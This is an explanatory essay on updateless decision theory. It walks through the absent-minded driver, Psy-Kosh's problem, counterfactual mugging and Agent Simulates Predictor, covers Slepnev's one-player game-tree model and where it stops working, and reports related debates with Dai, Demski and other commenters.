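Milano and Perea support this with a betting argument. Someone offers the driver one bet before he leaves and another at every intersection, both on whether he will end up somewhere safe (at home or the motel). A safe trip reaches two intersections, so on such a trip he makes the second bet twice. They prove that unless his odds of a safe ending double when he sees an intersection, he can be led to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Their way of updating doubles the odds.

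This is a good argument for frequency beliefs, but it doesn't establish 0.53, because the roadside bet pays at every visit and the trip pays only once. A LessWrong commenter had already derived the same formula in 2009 and objected to maximizing it because it counts a trip through both intersections twice. A driver who uses 0.53 averages about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 if he keeps to his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry showed that he can keep his frequency beliefs and still choose 2/3 by treating his present action as the only one he controls.

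Most of the literature supports keeping the plan. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees that the driver's evaluation changes on the road but considers the danger of abandoning the plan only apparent. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) reformulates games with chance moves and finds that 2/3 is the driver's only equilibrium. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models a forgetful person responding to repeated offers. The equilibria are the same whether that person plans in advance or decides at each offer, but planning in advance makes the calculation easier because it requires no beliefs about what time it is.

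### Why not just recompute the plan?

Wei Dai raised this question on LessWrong in 2009. The driver could remember the planning-optimal policy, or work it out again at each intersection, and follow it. Dai wondered why Aumann, Hart and Perry had instead developed a more complicated test that requires a belief about location. Several policies may pass this test, and none passes if the driver has no coin. Dai suggested that the simple solution may have looked too obvious to publish, or that ignoring the probability of being at the first intersection may have seemed wrong.

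Aumann, Hart and Perry agree with Dai that the driver should follow his plan, concluding that "one should do what one planned to do". The two sides differ over a driver who has no plan to remember. For Aumann, Hart and Perry, the driver can coordinate his choices at the two intersections only at the planning stage. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a driver who never stopped to plan could therefore keep exiting and see no reason to change. Dai's driver works out on the road what he would have planned in the bar, and continues.

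But Dai wasn't fully satisfied with UDT either. In the discussion under his post, he complained that it gets the right answer without computing or using the probability of being at the first intersection, so "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying". Piccione and Rubinstein had also found that probability odd, because whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. In standard decision theory, a state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does.

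An agent using UDT can decide whether to accept bets on the road without the probability of being at the first intersection. For the passenger's \$30 ticket, the agent compares the policies "buy at every intersection" and "never buy", finds that buying gains \$5 per trip, and buys. But this calculation doesn't give a passenger that probability if they want to know it.

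## Which other problems does the model solve, and where does it stop?

After the absent-minded driver, Slepnev's 2014 post covers four more problems. Two of them fit on a game tree if several people are counted as one player. Counterfactual mugging fits if one accepts a particular way of drawing it, and Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit at all.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

This problem is named after the LessWrong user who posed it, and Slepnev had restated it in *Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem?* (2010). Ten people want to raise money for the same charity. They go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "nay", the charity gets \$700. If they all say "yea",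 it gets \$1,000 on tails but only \$100 on heads. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

Before the toss, a joint plan to say "yea" is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 1000+\tfrac12\cdot 100=550$ dollars, and a plan to say "nay" is worth 700. But someone who becomes a decider should think tails is 90% likely, since tails produces nine times as many deciders. "Yea" then seems to be worth $0.9\cdot 1000+0.1\cdot 100=910$ dollars, which is more than 700. If every decider reasons like this, the charity gets \$150 less on average than if they all said "nay".

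In the tree, chance first picks the result of the toss and the deciders. A single player then makes one decision on heads, or nine in a row on tails, without knowing what the earlier answers were. If the player can't tell the rooms apart, all these decision points form one information set. A player who says "yea" with probability $q$ can expect to raise

$$\tfrac12\left[100q+700(1-q)\right]+\tfrac12\left[1000q^9+700(1-q)^9\right].$$

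This curve bends upward everywhere, so its highest point is at one of the ends, and "nay" is the better choice because it is worth \$700, compared with \$550 for "yea". Numbering the rooms would give ten information sets and let different people follow different rules, but it wouldn't help, because no plan in which some people say "yea" and others "nay" is worth more than \$355.

The drawing assumes that the ten people share one goal and that one policy covers all of them. It gives the right answer but doesn't show what is wrong with the other calculation. Slepnev asked readers to find that error in 2010, and offered "no points" for saying that UDT forces the right answer.

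The 90% is correct, but comparing 910 with 700 is an error. Suppose a decider holds the other answers fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry would recommend. If the others say "yea", then "yea" is worth \$910 and "nay" only \$70, because on tails the answers would no longer match. If the others say "nay", then "nay" is worth \$700 and "yea" \$10. Both answers are therefore action-optimal, and only the planning calculation distinguishes between them.

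A decider might instead assume that their answer determines what everyone says. Given that this person is a decider, the expected donation is then correctly \$910 for "yea" and \$700 for "nay", but acting on these figures gives the nine deciders on tails nine times the weight of the one on heads. One commenter removed the extra weight by crediting each decider with an equal share of the donation. This makes "yea" worth \$110 and "nay" \$140, each a fifth of its planning value. Another pointed out that the decider was forgetting the cases where someone else decides. Under a "yea" plan, a non-decider expects a donation of only \$190. Each person is equally likely to be a decider or not, so the overall expected donation is the average of \$910 and \$190, which is the planning value of \$550.

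### Wei Dai's coordination problem

In the problem that led to UDT 1.1, two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2 respectively, and each wins \$10 if one answers A and the other B. In the tree, copy 1 answers first, and copy 2 answers without knowing what copy 1 did. Each run visits each of the two information sets once, so a deterministic policy is good enough.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that copy 1 and copy 2 answer A. Each copy expects to win

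$$10\left[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\right]$$

dollars. Raising $a$ changes this at a rate of $10(1-2b)$, so whether A is a good answer for copy 1 depends entirely on what copy 2 does. "Answer A on seeing 1" has no value by itself. If both copies toss fair coins, each expects \$5, and neither can improve on that by changing alone. The model avoids this trap because its solution is the best complete policy.

The difficulty can arise even when no two policies tie for best. Slepnev gave an example in the comments under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018). An experimenter tells Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press. If both obey, they win \$500 each. If only one obeys, they win \$100 each, and otherwise nothing. Obeying is plainly best. But an agent that looks for a proof of the form "if everyone told to press button 1 does so, the payoff is such-and-such" has no easy way to find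 one, since the payoff may also depend on somebody told to press button 2. The policy "press whichever button you are told to" covers both cases and has a definite payoff.

*Functional Side Effects*, a LessWrong post about Dai's problem, objects that UDT 1.1 lets copy 1 act as if it fully controlled copy 2. The post accepts this assumption in Dai's problem but not in general, because the copies could have different utility functions. In the comments, its author imagines a case where copy 1 will be terminated if the answers match and copy 2 if they differ. The author would answer at random there, so that the other copy couldn't take advantage. Slepnev's model can't represent this conflict, because each leaf of his tree has a single utility.

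### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the player that it landed tails, and asks for \$100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the player \$10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would pay on tails. A player who updates on tails sees no gain in paying. But the policy of paying has an expected value of $\tfrac12\cdot 10000-\tfrac12\cdot 100=4950$ dollars.

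The payoff at a leaf can depend only on the path that leads there, so a tree can't reward the player on heads for what they would have done on tails. Slepnev solves this by adding a decision to the heads branch, made by Omega's simulation of the player. Like the real player, the simulation is told that the coin landed tails and has to choose whether to pay. It can't distinguish its situation from the real one, so the two decision points form one information set. A player who pays with probability $p$ expects $4950p$ dollars, so they should always pay.

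This tree involves no forgetting. Each run reaches the information set once, and the player's record is the same at both points, which makes it a game of perfect recall by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition. The disputes about the driver don't arise either. At the information set, the player gives each point a probability of 1/2, and paying still looks \$4,950 better than refusing. (If Omega ran its simulation before the toss, a run that landed tails would pass through the set twice, but the expected payoff would still be $4950p$.)

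So anyone who refuses to pay has to object to Slepnev's game tree, because within that tree they should pay. In the rival tree, the only decision comes after tails, and paying just loses \$100. Slepnev acknowledged that some people are comfortable with a decision point for the simulation, while others feel that it "leads to confusing questions about the nature of observation". Their discomfort is understandable, because in his tree, hearing that the coin landed tails is no evidence that it did.

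The drawing also assumes that the simulation cares about the real player's money. One commenter on the Psy-Kosh post described a version that drops this assumption. A coin picks one of two strangers, who don't care about each other, and that person is asked for \$100. If they agree, the other gets \$10,000. The sums are the same, but there are now two players with separate payoffs, and a selfish player has no reason to pay for the other's benefit.

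### Is it enough to think you might be the simulation?

The simulation's decision point suggests a way to defend good policies without UDT. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine its limits in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing \$1,000. A predictor has put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed. But suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the predictor's simulation. Taking one box then gains \$1,000,000 if it is the simulation and costs \$1,000 if it isn't, so the expected advantage is \$499,500.

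This reasoning extends to any case where the surroundings depend on the agent's policy as if someone had run a fixed number of simulations of the agent and reacted to their actions. The problem then becomes an ordinary game with imperfect recall, so Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem applies, and the best policy is a best choice for a causal decision theorist with frequency beliefs. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to every differentiable dependence, even if nobody runs a simulation, by adjusting the agent's beliefs about where it is. For dependences that are continuous but not differentiable, they get the result as the limit of increasingly accurate approximations.

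The beliefs can support bad policies too. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory of the first time erased, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability $p$, Theodora stays silent on each occasion with probability

$$\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

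This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, and with probability 5/6 did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. There are six simulated Dorotheas for each real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Her best policy, $p\approx 0.88$, is a best choice given these beliefs and has an expected payoff of about 2.19. But always testifying is also a best choice, and it gets her about 2.08. The same is true of $p\approx 0.36$, the worst possible policy, which gets her about 1.68.

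The approach fails in general when the dependence jumps, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for agents certain to take one box and left it empty at the slightest chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one discontinuous problem of this kind, no reasonable beliefs can support the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its action to influence that copy's action, and gives no probability to situations that can't occur. Slepnev's device has a similar limit. The expected payoff in a tree is a polynomial in the player's probabilities, so a predictor that only watches what simulated players do can't produce a jump.

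### A coin the player could check

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for the \$100 if the digit is odd. The player doesn't know the digit but could work it out with a long calculation. A version of the problem with this kind of "logical coin" appeared on LessWrong in September 2009. Slepnev thought paying was probably still right, but that his model lacked the detail to show it.

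A commenter called lackofcheese drew the tree anyway, giving the two possibilities a probability of 1/2 each and letting the player calculate the digit before answering. The best policy is to pay without calculating, and to pay even after calculating. Slepnev agreed that this was the right answer but objected that lackofcheese hadn't explained what a prior over mathematical facts is. One of the two branches describes a logically inconsistent world, and he asked how we know that calculating the digit by another method there would give the same result "rather than blow up the calculator or something". He thought that once someone defines the prior precisely, the problem starts to look more like programs or logical formulas than a diagram.

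lackofcheese conceded that the prior was a big assumption, while seeing little case for anything other than 50/50, and then suggested a trick. The player could derive as many consequences as possible from the apparent value of the digit and watch for a contradiction. A contradiction would mean that this is only Omega's hypothetical world, so the player should pay. Otherwise the player should refuse.

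If this worked, the player could tell the two decision points apart. The points would then belong in separate information sets, and the best policy would collect \$10,000 in one case and lose nothing in the other. Slepnev's objection therefore seems right. Whoever draws the tree must already know what a reasoner could discover inside an impossible world.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher proposed the *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem in 2010 on a mailing list about decision theory, and Slepnev later formalized it in a LessWrong post. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about it in general terms. The agent can simulate the predictor and so find out what is in the opaque box. Once it knows, taking both boxes looks better by \$1,000 whatever the prediction was. The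 predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the extra computing power costs the agent nearly a million dollars.

Slepnev's own version used an agent that searches for proofs about how much it would get from each action. The agent finds a proof that if it takes both boxes, it gets \$1,000, and a "spurious" proof that if it takes one box, it gets nothing. It therefore takes both boxes. Both statements are true, but the second is true only because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true.

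Small changes in what the agent and Omega can each prove can reverse the result. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an agent that searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, takes one box when Omega relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic, a weaker system, and Omega fills the box. If the two swap methods, the agent fails, and the post identifies this case with Agent Simulates Predictor. The actions and payoffs are the same in both cases, so a tree that records only these can't explain the difference. Slepnev wrote that his model can't capture Agent Simulates Predictor at all, because logical uncertainty is the whole point of that problem.

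lackofcheese tried to draw this one too. The agent has two information sets, one for each prediction it might discover. If it would take one box in both, the predictor expects one box, and if it would take both boxes in both, the predictor expects that. But the problem doesn't say what happens if the agent's choice varies with the prediction. lackofcheese therefore used an unknown probability for each of the two remaining policies. Taking one box regardless is best unless a predictor facing an agent that always does the opposite of the prediction would predict one box with probability above 1000/1001. On this drawing, being able to simulate the predictor is no different from playing Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent.

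Slepnev still felt that logical uncertainty had to be "tackled head on, rather than kept unspecified behind diagrams". lackofcheese largely agreed, saying that the best strategy for a given diagram is uncontroversial, but that we also need a theory of why the diagram should be drawn one way and not another. They also discussed a predictor that fills the box only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the agent will take one box. Slepnev thought his proof-searching agent would still take both boxes, for the same reason as before.

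### Finding the agent in the world

In a later LessWrong comment, Slepnev described the model's limit by distinguishing what he called "simple UDT" from "general UDT." Simple UDT is the one-player game. It applies when the agent knows the problem's possible histories and where every instance of itself occurs in them, and Slepnev considered it the complete and correct solution to such problems. General UDT applies when the problem doesn't mark the instances, such as when it is given as a program that computes a universe. The agent has to find the instances first, and then it can use simple UDT.

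His example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Someone builds a computer inside the grid and writes a program that controls robot arms to try to bring about certain patterns. The grid may contain several such computers, with different designs, all running the same program. The program receives a complete description of the grid's starting state, so it has no ordinary uncertainty, but it still has to recognize itself in that description and work out what would follow from each possible output. Some automata can run equally well forward or backward in time, so the program can't rely on causes coming before effects. Slepnev suggested using what the program can prove about its outputs, and said that this approach has many problems, mostly involving logical uncertainty and limited computing power.

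Dai's original theory left the same work to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", and the tree model starts only after that work is finished.

### Players who share a goal

Slepnev's trees turn several people into one player, and in 2018 he gave a reason for those people to go along with it. If all the players in a game have the same utility function, then "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is because the joint policy already gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. A player can therefore follow UDT for individual reasons. Slepnev had been telling people for years that UDT couldn't be used in real life, because it required proving detailed theorems about other people's minds. This version requires only that the others be rational enough, since none of them has any incentive to cheat.

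The argument covers the absent-minded driver, Psy-Kosh's problem and Dai's coordination problem. It doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the two players value the same outcome differently. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Slepnev found it "a bit worrying" that the argument left out even the perfectly symmetric version, but he came to see this as a sensible boundary that leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma to a theory of bargaining.

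A commenter objected that players who each choose unilaterally can end up in a poor equilibrium, much as Taylor's condition admits policies that aren't optimal. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but neither wants to hunt it alone. "Everyone says yea" in Psy-Kosh's problem is a poor equilibrium of the same kind. Slepnev answered that his players follow the equilibrium that is best for everyone, with some rule for breaking ties, which every decision theory needs. He proposed extending this to players with different utilities whenever a group of them can jointly guarantee each member's best possible result, as the hunters can.

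This works only if the others follow the same rule. Another commenter noted that if the other deciders have settled on "yea", a lone "nay" does harm. The argument then shows only that a player is justified in assuming that the others use UDT. Slepnev accepted this wording but added that he was very unsure about the idea and kept changing his mind.

### Does UDT fail where the model stops?

Abram Demski, another writer on decision theory in the same circle, drew on Slepnev's list to argue more harshly that UDT itself fails on the problems the tree can't represent. In his view, UDT makes sense where there is one agent and no logical uncertainty.

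One of Demski's reasons is that thinking is a kind of updating. An agent that works out a digit of pi has learned something, just as it would by looking at a coin, so an agent that thinks before choosing its policy is no longer updateless. If it chooses before thinking, it relies on poor early beliefs, and no known theory guarantees that such beliefs will be good enough.

His other reason concerns several agents with different goals. A UDT agent does well against opponents who only respond to its policy, because it can commit first. But two UDT agents each want to commit before the other and also to know how the other will respond, so both are under pressure to decide early, with little information. Demski thought that agents could find a good equilibrium only by learning from experience, real or imagined, and a UDT agent doesn't learn before choosing. He still thought it worthwhile to be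 updateless about ordinary facts such as coin tosses, though he was uneasy about treating logical facts so differently.

Slepnev replied that no player is best in every multiplayer game, because how well a player does depends on who the others are. He said UDT solves part of the problem and people should try to solve a bigger part, but the lack of a universally best player doesn't make UDT the best available theory. He asked Demski to illustrate each of his points with a precise toy problem, because working on such problems had been Slepnev's most productive approach.
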